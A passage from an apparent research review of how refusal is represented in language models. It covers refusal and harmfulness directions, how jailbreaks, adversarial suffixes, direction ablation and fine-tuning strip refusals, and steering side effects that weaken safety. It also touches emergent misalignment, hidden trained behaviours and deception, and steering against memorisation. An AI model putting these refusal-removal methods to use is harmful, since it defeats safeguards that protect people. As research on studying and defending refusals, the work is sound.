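The contrast was even sharper when Wang and colleagues told models to refuse every request. The direction that controlled refusals of harmful requests had little effect on these refusals. Removing five directions at once did not stop them in the Llama model, and in the Qwen model it damaged the coherence of the output. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that activations for mistaken refusals of harmless requests vary along more dimensions than those for refusals of harmful requests.

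The claim that one direction controls refusal holds best for refusals of harmful requests, which are the refusals that matter most when a developer releases weights.

### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

In a chat model's input, a few template tokens follow the user's request and mark where the answer should begin. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last template token in two Llama models and one Qwen model. They looked closely at harmful requests that the models answered and harmless ones that they refused. Activations for these mistakes grouped mostly by whether the request was harmful at the end of the request, and by whether the model refused at the end of the template. Leaving out the template tokens reduced refusals of harmful requests from 96–100% to 59–85%,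 so these tokens seem to contribute to the decision to refuse.

Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the template. In Llama 2, the two had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1. Both could make Llama 3 refuse harmless requests, at rates of up to 94% for the harmfulness direction and 100% for the refusal direction, so this result alone could not distinguish them.

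To separate harmfulness from refusal, the researchers followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No", so the word that sounds like compliance now meant that the request was harmful. When they added the harmfulness direction to harmless requests, the model began to answer "Certainly", whereas adding the refusal direction mostly left its answer at "No". Subtracting the harmfulness direction from harmful requests also changed the model's judgement, but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

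If recognising harm and refusing are separate, the edit can cut the link between them without affecting recognition, which would help explain why removing refusal does so little other damage. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) disabled the attention components responsible for refusal and then strongly amplified the harmfulness signal, but refusals did not return. *SafeDepth* (2026) adds examples from a system that can skip layers. A classifier at layer 16 could distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones very well, yet running or skipping a single later layer could still reverse the outcome.

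How far the harmfulness and refusal directions separate depends on the layer. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *HARC* that the two directions in Llama-3.1-8B are close together in the middle layers and move apart in the late ones.

The refusal direction and the directions for moral content may also have different origins. Reblitz-Richardson followed OLMo-3-7B through training, using saved versions its developer had released. The directions for moral content formed during pretraining and survived later training with a single rotation of about 40 degrees. The refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its closest counterpart in the pretrained model, roughly twice what a matched comparison would give by chance. It also lay in a part of the activations that normally varies very little. Such a new and narrow addition would be easy to remove without much damage.

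Other evidence suggests that refusal training builds on behaviour already present in the pretrained model. Joad and colleagues cite Connor Kissane and colleagues (2024), who found that pretrained models refuse a substantial share of harmful requests and that refusal directions from chat models also work in them. The low similarity in one model does not rule this out.

### What jailbreaks change inside a model

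Two early studies seem to disagree about what happens when a jailbreak works. Zou and colleagues found a direction that distinguished harmful from harmless requests in the chat model Vicuna-13B with over 90% accuracy. The model refused 65% of harmful requests when they added a handwritten jailbreak, and only 16% when they added a string of characters found by automated search. The direction's accuracy stayed above 90% in both cases, so they concluded that the model had not simply mistaken the harmful requests for safe ones.

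Arditi and colleagues studied one such string, called an adversarial suffix, in Qwen 1.8B. They gave the model 128 harmful requests with no suffix, with the adversarial suffix, and with random suffixes of the same length. The activations aligned strongly with the refusal direction when the requests had no suffix or a random one. With the adversarial suffix, the alignment fell to about the level seen for harmless requests. The researchers traced much of the drop to eight attention heads, components that carry information from one token to another. These heads normally drew on the harmful request, but when the adversarial suffix was present they drew mostly on the suffix.

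The two findings are compatible if Zou's team measured harmfulness and Arditi's team measured refusal. Zhao and colleagues provide the most direct support, because they measured both signals on the same jailbreak prompts. Adversarial suffixes and jailbreak templates generally suppressed the refusal signal, but the harmfulness signal sometimes stayed high. By contrast, attempts to persuade the model sometimes made its activations resemble those for harmless requests.

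We can only infer that the direction in Vicuna represents the same thing as Zhao's harmfulness direction, since the teams used different models and methods. They also reported different quantities. A signal can weaken and still classify well. For example, if harmful requests normally score 5 and harmless ones 1, a jailbreak that lowers the harmful scores to 3 leaves a clear gap. This could explain part of the difference between the results, but probably not all of it, because the signal in Qwen fell almost to the harmless level. Arditi and colleagues also acknowledge that their analysis covers only one model and one suffix.

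Chua and colleagues showed that different jailbreaks affect different signals. In Llama-3.1-8B, asking the model to play an unrestricted character suppressed the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal. Rewording the request suppressed only the harmfulness signal, and disguising it as code suppressed both. The single-direction explanation does not easily account for the rewording result, because the model gave harmful answers to those prompts while the refusal direction was still active.

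Once the model had started to answer, the harmfulness signal came back, though less strongly for the requests disguised as code. Chua and colleagues suggest that by then it was too late to change the course of the answer. They then trained models in which the harmfulness and refusal signals rise together, but they designed this defence for attacks through prompts, not for someone who can edit the weights.

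### The first few words of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. They call this shallow safety alignment. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96% of its responses to 330 harmful requests. When Qi and colleagues made pretrained models without safety training start their answers with a refusal phrase, the most effective phrase reduced the share of harmful responses from 69% to 2% for Llama-2-7B and from 85% to 1% for Gemma 7B. Pretraining had already taught the models how a refusal usually continues, so safety training could succeed by making the opening more likely.

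They then tested whether safety training had taken this shortcut. They gave a chat model and its pretrained counterpart the same harmful answers and compared the probabilities each assigned to the next token. The two models differed far more over the first few tokens than later. When the researchers supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful responses rose from near zero to over 50%.

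Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the training examples. People rarely write answers that start to help with a harmful request and then refuse. When models learn from rewards for their own answers, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces harmful text that could lower its reward, so it has little chance to learn to recover from a bad start.

This also helps explain why fine-tuning removes refusals so quickly. Six fine-tuning updates on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 87.9%. The probabilities of the first few tokens changed the most.

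Shallow alignment fits well with the finding that a single direction controls refusal. Arditi and colleagues compute this direction at the template tokens, just before the model produces its first word. Removing it could replace a refusing opening with a helpful one, and the model would then continue from that opening. But they remove the direction at every token, so their experiments do not show that changing the opening alone would have the same effect.

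A model's refusal behaviour may be shallow even when it can recognise harm deep into an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted template tokens partway through answers and read the activations there. The later the tokens were inserted, the more clearly the activations distinguished harmful content from harmless content. The model had the information it needed to refuse late in an answer, but did not normally use it.

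Reasoning models don't fit the original description of shallow alignment as well, because their chain of thought can determine whether they refuse before the answer begins. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models as shallowly aligned, but its method trains a model to assess a conversation before responding. The differences between that model and an unaligned version were spread across the whole assessment.

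### What an intervention can show about a direction

Knowing that a direction causally affects refusals is not enough to tell what it represents. Zhao's harmfulness and refusal directions both cause refusals, and Zou's happiness direction made a model comply with harmful requests. A researcher who looked only at the happiness direction's effect on compliance might have mistaken it for a safety direction.

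Another weakness of removal tests is that a network may have backups. Joad and colleagues cite work by Prakash and colleagues (2026) on refusal features that stay dormant until someone suppresses earlier ones. So if refusals continue after an edit, the direction may still have contributed to them before. Joad and colleagues say that their own interventions do not establish that a direction causally mediates refusal.

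A direction found by optimisation may control the output without playing any part in the model's normal operation. Wollschläger and colleagues checked one of their independent directions by searching for prompt suffixes that would suppress it. The suffixes they found jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction did. Text can therefore influence that direction, although these suffixes were not ordinary text.

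Tests are more informative when competing interpretations predict different results, as with Zhao's harm question. Reblitz-Richardson instead swapped parts of the activations between matched requests, so that the new values came from real prompts. Swapping more of the moral directions in OLMo-3 changed its moral judgements more, but the effect on refusal levelled off at what a single harm direction could achieve. About three quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral directions. This test used 42 pairs of requests and one model. Less decisive comparisons suggested that refusal in Llama-3.1-8B draws on broader moral content, and the results for Qwen2.5-7B were unclear.

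Someone can use a direction to remove refusals without knowing what it represents. But a defence that detects harmfulness from the activations needs a direction that tracks harmfulness, and its developer has to check this for each model because model families differ.

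## Safety audits of steering meant for harmless purposes

Removing a refusal direction is meant to stop a model from refusing, but most people who steer models have other aims, such as getting answers in a fixed format, a warmer tone or fewer invented facts. Since 2025, several groups have tested whether steering for these purposes also weakens refusals. It often does, though usually much less than a deliberate attack does, and researchers disagree about why.

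### Random directions and harmless features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, tested steering vectors chosen without regard to refusal. Some were random directions, and others were sparse autoencoder features, which people often use for steering because each has a readable label. The main test used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, none of which the unsteered models answered. The researchers tried 1,000 random directions on models from three families (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B) and 1,000 features on the Llama model. They kept the steering weak enough that scores on a general knowledge test hardly fell.

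Another language model judged the answers and counted incoherent ones as safe. People checked 100 answers that the judge had labelled harmful and disagreed with the label on six. This check could not reveal harmful answers that the judge had missed, so the true rates may be somewhat higher than reported.

Random directions produced an average harmful compliance rate of 4.6% in the Llama model and 3.8% in the Qwen model. The features also averaged 4.6% in the Llama model, although the researchers added them at a different layer. Requests for help with fraud succeeded most often in that model, at 13%, while those about sexual content or economic harm succeeded 0.1% of the time.

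The first preprint of *The Rogue Scalpel*, from September 2025, reported harmful compliance rates of 2–27% for random steering and a further 2 to 4 percentage points for features. The February 2026 revision and the abstract for the ICLR 2026 conference give 1–13% and describe the effect of features as comparable. The revision used weaker steering and a different layer, which probably explains much of the drop. A model's rate clearly depends on how it is steered. In a test with a single request, the Llama model's rate rose to 18% under the strongest steering, while the Falcon model's peaked at 3% and then fell because its answers stopped making sense.

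Of the 1,000 features, 817 made the Llama model comply with at least one request and 353 with at least five. An average compliance rate of 4.6% over 100 requests means that a typical feature works on four or five of them, which makes these counts less surprising. More worryingly, the features' labels did not indicate which ones were dangerous. Some of the most effective features represented modal verbs, lists of options and brand identity, and the strongest one worked on 35 requests. A feature that worked on one category of request was not much more likely than others to work on another category, so a developer could not find the dangerous features by testing each on a handful of requests.

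Korznikov and colleagues also tried the brand identity feature through a public steering service run by Goodfire, the company that trained the autoencoder. With the service's default settings, the Llama model answered several harmful requests. It began some answers with a disclaimer and presented others as fiction.

An attacker would gain little from random steering, because removing a refusal direction works far better. The problem affects people who steer a model for ordinary reasons and assume that its refusals won't change.

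### Vectors for compliance and formatting

A company may steer a model before offering it to the public as a hosted service. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied this situation using two steering vectors in Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B. The first was meant to reduce needless refusals. They found it by pairing 100 harmless instructions with the openings of a refusal and a helpful answer, then looking for the direction that separated the two. The second was meant to produce JSON, a structured format that other programs can read. It was the difference between the model's mean activations on requests with and without an instruction to answer in JSON.

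Both vectors worked as intended. The compliance vector cut refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1% in Gemma and from 9% to 6% in Llama-2, and the JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON by 6 to 13 percentage points. But both also made the models answer more of the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench. The compliance vector raised the share that Llama-3 answered from 2% to 38.5%, and the JSON vector raised Llama-2's share from 0% to 11.5%.

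The researchers then combined steering with three automated jailbreak methods, which repeatedly reword a request based on the model's answers. The table shows how often Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with harmful requests.

| Jailbreak method | Requests | No steering | JSON vector | Compliance vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoP | 400 | 77% | 89% | 95% |
| PAIR | 50 | 10% | 14% | 20% |
| TAP | 50 | 20% | 26% | 34% |

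The last two rows rest on few requests. The rise from 10% to 14%, for example, amounts to two more answers.

The compliance vector was likely to affect refusals in general, even though its data were harmless, because it points from refusing toward complying. The JSON vector is a better test of accidental harm because its purpose is unrelated to refusal.

Xiong and colleagues explain both effects partly by shallow alignment, the tendency of safety training to change mainly the first few words of an answer. They found that the steered and unsteered models' token probabilities differed most at the start of the answer. A vector that favours an opening bracket makes the answer less likely to start with "I'm sorry", and the model then continues from the bracket.

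They also found that steering moved the activations for harmful requests toward those for harmless ones. In a two-dimensional map of the activations at a late layer, about 60% of harmful requests ended up on the harmless side with either vector. Maps of this type distort distances, so the percentage is only a rough illustration. A simple example shows how such a shift can make a model comply. Suppose a model refuses whenever a harmfulness score w·x is above 4, where x is the activation and w is the direction along which the model measures harmfulness. Adding a steering vector v with strength a changes the score by a(w·v). If a request scores 5, w·v is −0.5 and a is 3, the score falls to 3.5 and the model complies.

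### Vectors for personality and opinions

Steering toward a trait can weaken or strengthen refusals, depending on the trait. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested vectors for sycophancy, openness, self-awareness and other traits in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They used contrastive activation addition, a common form of difference-in-means. It compares activations for the same multiple-choice question followed by two answers, one that shows the trait and one that shows its opposite.

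The researchers gave the models 100 harmful requests, first in plain form and then with each of two simple jailbreak templates. Across all tests, steering raised the harmful compliance rate by as much as 57 percentage points and lowered it by as much as 50. With plain requests, the change was usually less than 15 points. One exception was Qwen2.5-14B, whose rate rose from 4% to 42% when it was steered toward self-awareness, and to 80% when a jailbreak template was added. Within the Qwen family, the larger models complied less often without steering, but steering changed their rates more.

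Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally increased compliance with harmful requests, as one might expect of traits that make a model more agreeable. A vector for coordinating with other AI systems reduced it, which is harder to explain. A vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights also reduced it, but made the models refuse many more harmless requests. Auditors who tested only harmful requests would have mistaken the vector's effect for an improvement in safety.

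### Side effects on other behaviour

Steering can disturb behaviours other than refusal. *SteeringSafety* (2026), a benchmark presented at ICML, covers nine areas, including bias, hallucination, social behaviour and moral judgement. It compares five steering methods on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. All five methods changed behaviour they were not meant to change. Scores for social behaviour worsened most, by up to 76%. Steering against refusal often impaired commonsense moral judgement, by up to 26%. Reblitz-Richardson, however, found that removing the refusal direction from OLMo-3-7B left its moral judgements almost unchanged. Steering against hallucination shifted one model's political leaning 21% to the right and another's 19% to the left.

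Some of this damage may be a general loss of quality, since a model that produces incoherent text will do badly on most tests even if its values have not changed. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, point out that an earlier version of the benchmark did not check whether the steered text was coherent.

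In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also misbehaved in unrelated conversations, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether a steering vector could cause it too. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code and gave the original and fine-tuned versions the same coding requests. They used the average difference between the two versions' activations as the steering vector and added a multiple of it to the original model's activations.

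The table shows how often each of six models gave an answer that was both harmful and coherent, on the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
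| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.4% |

On a second set of 300 requests, steering raised the share of harmful requests that Qwen3.5-27B answered from 0% to 35.3%. Vectors from fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports also made this model answer harmful requests more often. The steered models' harmful answers contained less unrequested code than those of the fine-tuned models, so they looked more like ordinary answers.

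Steering had higher rates than fine-tuning in every row, but it isn't clear that steering is inherently more dangerous. The researchers added several times the average shift that fine-tuning had caused, and this larger shift alone may explain the higher rates. The exact figures are also uncertain. Another test of Qwen3.5-27B in the same study, apparently with the same settings, gave 33.6% instead of 23.3%.

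The tests also cover only part of emergent misalignment. Betley's team distinguished it from an ordinary jailbreak because their models could still refuse direct harmful requests while giving disturbing answers to open questions. Both test sets used by Cao and colleagues consist of direct harmful requests, so the results mainly show a loss of refusals.

For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on secure code and computed a vector in the same way. With this vector added, the original model gave no harmful answers to the 613 requests, and all but one of its answers were coherent. So adding a vector derived from fine-tuning on code does not always remove refusals.

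Fine-tuning on secure code did weaken refusals. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 9.9% of requests in one test set and 15% in the other. Whatever weakened its refusals was either missing from the average difference in activations or too small to matter. The researchers also did not adjust the two vectors to the same length. If secure code changed the activations less than insecure code did, its vector would have been shorter and its effect weaker. The random directions that Korznikov's team used were all equally long, which may help explain why they weakened refusals when the vector from secure code did not.

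### Overlap with the refusal direction

Li and colleagues attribute the changes in refusal mainly to overlap with the refusal direction. They measured the cosine similarity between each trait vector and the refusal direction, then compared it with the vector's effect on harmful compliance under one of the jailbreak templates. In five of the six models, the correlation ranged from −0.92 to −0.95. Vectors pointing away from the refusal direction increased compliance, and those pointing toward it reduced compliance. In Qwen2.5-14B, each 0.1 decrease in cosine similarity went with an extra rise in compliance of about 18 percentage points per unit of steering strength. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, showed no such relationship.

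To test whether the overlap was a cause, the researchers removed it from each vector before steering by applying the directional ablation formula to the vector instead of the model's activations. This would have eliminated the vectors' effect on refusals if the overlap were the whole cause, but in the five larger models it reduced the effect by only about 15% to 25% on average. Overlap is therefore much more useful for predicting which vectors are dangerous than for explaining why they are.

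Li and colleagues suggest that the effect may remain because refusal depends on other directions that the vectors still overlap with, or because later layers recreate the part that the adjustment removed. Another possible explanation is that vectors pointing away from refusal have something else in common, such as making the model more ready to agree, that separately affects refusals.

Overlap with the refusal direction explains the results of Korznikov and colleagues much less well. Their 30 most harmful sparse autoencoder features had an average cosine similarity of 0.027 with a known refusal direction, and the feature that worked on 35 requests had a similarity of 0.005. We need to know what similarity to expect by chance to judge whether these values are small.

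Activations in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 dimensions. Imagine the refusal direction as one of 4,096 directions that are all perpendicular to one another. For any vector of length 1, the squares of its cosines with all these directions add up to 1. A random vector has no reason to favour any of them, so the average squared cosine with the refusal direction is 1/4,096. The typical size of the cosine is the square root of that:

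√(1/4,096) = 1/64 ≈ 0.016

With so many dimensions, the cosines follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1/64. The table shows how many of 1,000 random directions should point away from the refusal direction by at least a given amount.

| Cosine with the refusal direction | Expected number out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Below −1/64 (−0.016) | 159 |
| Below −2/64 (−0.031) | 23 |
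| Below −3/64 (−0.047) | 1 |
| Below −0.1 | Fewer than one in a million |

Of the 1,000 random directions, 387 made the Llama model comply with at least five requests. Random directions that overlap substantially with the refusal direction are far too rare to explain this. Assuming several refusal directions barely changes that conclusion, because a random direction's typical overlap with a group of five perpendicular directions is still only √(5/4,096), or about 0.035.

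The pattern of successes is also evidence against a single cause. If every harmful vector worked by pushing against one refusal direction, a vector strong enough to get an answer to a difficult request should usually get answers to easier ones too. Korznikov and colleagues found only a weak tendency for this to happen.

The calculation rules out large overlaps, but a small overlap might still matter. A random vector as long as the activation, with a cosine of −1/64, would shift the activation along the refusal direction by about 1.6% of the activation's length. That could be enough to make the model comply with a borderline request if activations normally vary very little along the refusal direction, as Reblitz-Richardson found in OLMo-3-7B. Half of all random directions point at least slightly away from refusal, which would be more than enough to account for the 387.

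The features provide some evidence against the possibility that small overlaps with the refusal direction cause the effect. Among seven features that each worked on at least 25 requests, four had a positive cosine with the refusal direction and three had a negative one. If the overlaps were responsible, nearly all the cosines should have had the same sign. For random directions, researchers could test this by removing the overlap before steering, as Li's team did, and measuring how much of the effect remains.

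The two groups may both be right about the vectors they studied. A trait such as sycophancy is plausibly related to refusing, so its vector can have a real overlap with the refusal direction, while a random vector almost never does. The part of the effect that Li's team could not remove may have the same cause as the effect of random vectors. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that steering interferes with the non-linear processing that leads a model to refuse. This would fit their finding that random steering worked best in the early and middle layers, but they have not identified the processing involved.

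Strong overlap with the refusal direction is a good reason to reject a steering vector, but a vector with low overlap can still be unsafe.

### Steering that restores honesty

Steering can also correct bad behaviour. Herbster and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B system prompts that told them to hide their mistakes from users or to dismiss people in distress. They then steered the models back toward honesty or compassion.

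They compared ordinary addition with two methods that change only some tokens. Both measure how far each activation extends along the honesty direction and leave it alone if the value is above a threshold, which a classifier sets between honest and dishonest answers. Below the threshold, one method moves the activation to a fixed target, and the other reflects it to the opposite side of the threshold. If ρ is the current value, m the threshold and s the target, the new values are:

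fixed target: ρ′ = s

reflection: ρ′ = 2m − ρ

Suppose that the threshold is 1.5 and the target is 2. The table shows what happens to three tokens.

| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Adding 1 to every token | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Fixed target | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Reflection | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

Addition shifts token C even though that token needs no correction. Reflection makes a large change to token A and a small one to token B.

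All three methods restored much of the lost honesty and compassion, but ordinary addition damaged general ability the most and caused the most repetition in long conversations. Reflection did the least damage, and the fixed target did nearly as well, except when the researchers steered the Llama model toward honesty. In that case many neutral tokens fell near or below the threshold, so the method changed them unnecessarily.

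The same honesty vector also worked in situations the researchers had not designed it for. They fine-tuned the Llama model on risky financial advice, which lowered its score on MASK, a test of honesty, from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering with the fixed target raised the score to 79.4%, and reflection raised it to 74.6%, both well above the original model's score. The vector came from the model before fine-tuning, so its effect afterwards suggests that fine-tuning left the honesty direction largely intact.

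In the game Among Us, where hidden impostors try to deceive the other players, steering the impostors toward honesty raised the other players' win rate from 49% to as much as 95%. Steering also helped investigators find hidden behaviour that other researchers had deliberately trained into models. The investigators succeeded in roughly 80% to 90% of cases, compared with about 40% with an earlier honesty-steering tool.

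These results show that a well-chosen direction can improve behaviour across several settings, but they do not establish whether the model still refuses requests as it did before steering. Herbster and colleagues leave steering on refusal to future work, and vectors meant for other harmless purposes have weakened refusals. Anyone who runs their own copy of an open-weight model can also leave out the correction.

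### Attempts to limit side effects

Removing the refusal direction from a steering vector before using it is the simplest remedy, but Li's results suggest that most of the effect will remain. Xiong and colleagues computed their compliance vector from both harmless instructions and harmful requests, so that it also carried information about safety. In a preliminary test, the models kept the intended benefit and resisted harmful requests better than with the original vector.

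Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, take a more general approach. They define collateral damage as the average squared change along the directions that steering was not meant to affect:

damage = average of (f·(x′ − x))² over the other features f

Here x is the activation before steering and x′ is the activation after it. The method fixes how closely x′ must align with the chosen direction, then searches for the x′ that does the least damage. Since nobody has a full list of a model's features, the method estimates damage from how activations vary over a sample of text, giving more weight to changes along heavily used directions.

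The measure of collateral damage seems to track real losses in accuracy. In Qwen2.5-14B, its correlation with accuracy on six benchmarks was below −0.9. At the same level of steering success, the method kept accuracy up to 20% higher than ordinary addition did.

However, Nguyen and colleagues measure steering success by how often the model complies with harmful requests. Their results therefore show that the method can remove a model's refusals while protecting its other abilities, which makes it as useful to an attacker as to a careful developer. In principle, the same framework could protect refusals by giving extra weight to the directions involved in them. But researchers would first have to identify those directions, and the dispute over overlap shows that knowledge of them is incomplete.

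Until then, the practical safeguard is testing. Xiong and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests on the steered model, including tests with automated jailbreaks, whenever the vector, its strength or its position changes. The tests would need to cover many kinds of request, because results for one kind are a poor guide to results for another. A company can run these tests on its own service, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot test every vector that other people will add.

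## Experiments that turn memorised text up or down

Steering can make a model recite less of its training text, but there is little evidence that it can make a model recite more. In some experiments, adding a vector has made models output short memorised items, such as names and phone numbers, more often. But as of December 2026, no published experiment appears to show that adding a general steering vector makes a model reproduce more long passages word for word. Ordinary prompting, by contrast, can make one open-weight model reproduce almost a whole novel.

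### Famous quotations

In 2023, Zou and colleagues looked for a direction in a model's activations that represents memorisation. They found a direction that separated popular quotations from imitations written by GPT-4, and found another in the same way using famous openings of books, plays and poems. Each direction accurately classified new examples of both quotations and openings as memorised or not.

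They then gave LLaMA-2-13B the beginnings of more than 100 well-known quotations that they had not used to find the directions. They added or subtracted each direction while the model completed the quotations. For comparison, they also tried each direction with its entries shuffled. The table shows how often the model completed a quotation exactly.

| Change to the activations | Direction from quotations | Direction from literary openings |
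|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| Shuffled vector | 85.4% | 87.4% |
| Direction added | 81.6% | 84.5% |
| Direction subtracted | 47.6% | 37.9% |

Subtracting either direction cut exact matches by roughly half, while the shuffled vectors had little effect, so the drop was not something that any vector of that size would cause. The model's accuracy in giving the years of well-known events fell only from 97.2% to 96.2%, and Zou and colleagues conclude that the direction corresponds to rote memorisation, not to general knowledge. This check is narrow, though, because a year is much shorter than a quotation and may be harder to disrupt.

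It is also unclear exactly what the directions represent. Famous quotations differ from GPT-4's imitations in fame, age and style as well as in being memorised, so a direction for any of these differences could separate the two sets.

Adding the directions did not increase recitation, but the experiment could hardly have detected an increase. All the percentages in the table fit a set of 103 quotations. If the set was that size, the unaltered model completed 92 and missed 11, so even a perfect method could have added only 11 (a ceiling effect). The model may never have memorised some of those 11, in which case no vector could have helped it complete them.

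On the same assumption, adding the directions lost eight and five quotations, while the shuffled vectors lost four and two. These differences of four and three quotations are too small to show that adding the directions did specific harm.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would use passages that a model has stored but seldom reproduces. Researchers would have to know what was in the training data and be able to tell recall from good guessing, since a model can sometimes complete a predictable passage it has never seen.

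Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, built a set-up that would suit a test of whether steering increases recall of memorised text, although they used it for other purposes. They took a partly trained Pythia model, an open model with public training data, and continued training two copies of it. One copy saw chosen passages at a chosen frequency, and the other saw the same data without them. If a steering vector increased exact matches to those passages only in the first copy, the extra matches would have to come from memory.

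Researchers can also use this set-up to control how well a model memorises a passage. After a single exposure, a 6.9-billion-parameter model could reproduce at most about 12 tokens on average, and repetition lengthened the memorised stretch. A few repetitions should therefore produce partly memorised passages, which would leave room for steering to improve recall.

The length of the passages matters too. Studies of extraction commonly use 100-token sequences, with the first 50 tokens as the prompt and the last 50 as the target, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026). Most count only exact matches, so a copy with one changed word is counted as a failure.

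Exact matching can also hide a gradual change. Suppose a model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.90. If the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, the chance of producing the whole passage is

0.90⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005, or 0.5%.

If steering raised each probability to 0.95, the chance would be about 7.7%, or about 15 times higher. But if the software always picks the most likely token, the passage appears in full with or without steering, so the test shows no difference. A good test would therefore record each passage's probability as well as whether it appeared.

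### Steering against memorisation

Most later experiments have aimed to reduce recitation. In *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering*, Suri, Anand and Bhaskar (2025) asked Gemma-2-9B-IT for the opening lines of 40 well-known books. In 100 runs, they steered the model with randomly chosen sparse autoencoder features, at different strengths and in three layers. They scored each answer by the length of the longest sequence it shared with the real opening, allowing gaps.

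Strong steering lowered the score whether the researchers added or subtracted the feature, and no single feature stood out. A direction for memorisation should have opposite effects when added and when subtracted, so this looks more like general disruption. For example, when the researchers added a feature for San Francisco and asked for the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the model wrote about a foggy morning in that city instead.

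Suri and colleagues report that steering suppressed memorised text with minimal damage, but some of their results are less encouraging. They used GPT-2 to measure perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for the model to predict. The steered model's output had on average 1.9 times the perplexity of its normal output. A score for the quality of its paraphrases fell from 33.6 to between 13.9 and 21.9, depending on which of three layers was steered. Steering the latest of these layers did the least damage, and results on reasoning tests there stayed close to normal.

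Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, tried to avoid such damage by steering only at tokens that seem to involve memorised text. To find those tokens, they compared the model with a reference model that had seen less of the text in question. For each token, they calculated

ω = log(probability from the model) − log(probability from the reference model).

The paper's example is the sentence "Alice's phone number is 555-0142". Both models give the word "is" a high probability, so ω is close to zero for that word. Only the model that has memorised the sentence gives the right digits a high probability. If it gives a digit a probability of 0.9 and the reference model gives it 0.1, ω is about 2.2. In 12 combinations of model and data, the top tenth of tokens accounted for between 30% and 89% of the total positive signal.

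From the activations at such tokens, the method computes two directions. A probe u detects a token that needs correction, and a steering direction v changes the output. In its simplest form, with a strength b, the rule is

x′ = x − b(u·x)v if the size of u·x is above a threshold, and x′ = x otherwise.

Suppose the threshold is 1 and b is 0.5. A token with a probe value of 0.4 is unchanged, while a token with a value of 3 has 1.5v subtracted from its activation. The method no longer needs the reference model once the two directions are known. In tests on small language models, this selective method prevented recitation as completely as steering every token, and perplexity was 2.4 to 4.1 points lower.

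The table shows how much text larger models reproduced before and after steering. The Pythia models had learned the text in pretraining, while Qwen2.5-7B had learned personal records through fine-tuning on three or eight copies of each.

| Model and text | Reproduced before | Reproduced after | Effect on general performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, pretraining text | 52.9% | 6.9% | Perplexity rose from 21.8 to 28.3 |
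| Pythia-6.9B, pretraining text | 89.3% | 7.0% | Perplexity rose from 19.5 to 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, records seen three times | 77% | 1% | Utility score fell from 0.61 to 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, records seen eight times | 100% | 84% | Utility score fell from 0.60 to 0.47 |

Steering greatly reduced recitation in the first three cases, but did considerable damage. The model still recited most of the records it had seen eight times, so heavily repeated text may be the hardest to suppress. A version that steers only after two detections in a row did less damage, but the model still recited 35% of the records it had seen three times and all of those it had seen eight times. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether their directions could increase recitation.

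A model that no longer recites a passage in response to one prompt may still recite it in response to others. Huang, Yang and Potts examined methods that change a model's weights to prevent it from reciting chosen 50-token passages. After two of these methods, the original prompts still produced 22% of the passages in full. When the researchers changed the length of the prompts or replaced single words with similar ones, the figure rose to 56%.

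### Steering towards memorised answers

Huang, Fu and colleagues steered models towards memorised answers as well as away from them in *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024). They trained GPT-2 and fine-tuned a Llama 3.2 model on questions with two possible answers, one memorised and one reasoned. In one task, the prompt might say that Vicky and Rose are both eagles and that Rose is crimson, which suggests that Vicky is crimson too, but Vicky had always been red during training. In the other, addition problems containing certain pairs of numbers always had a meaningless code as their answer during training, instead of the sum.

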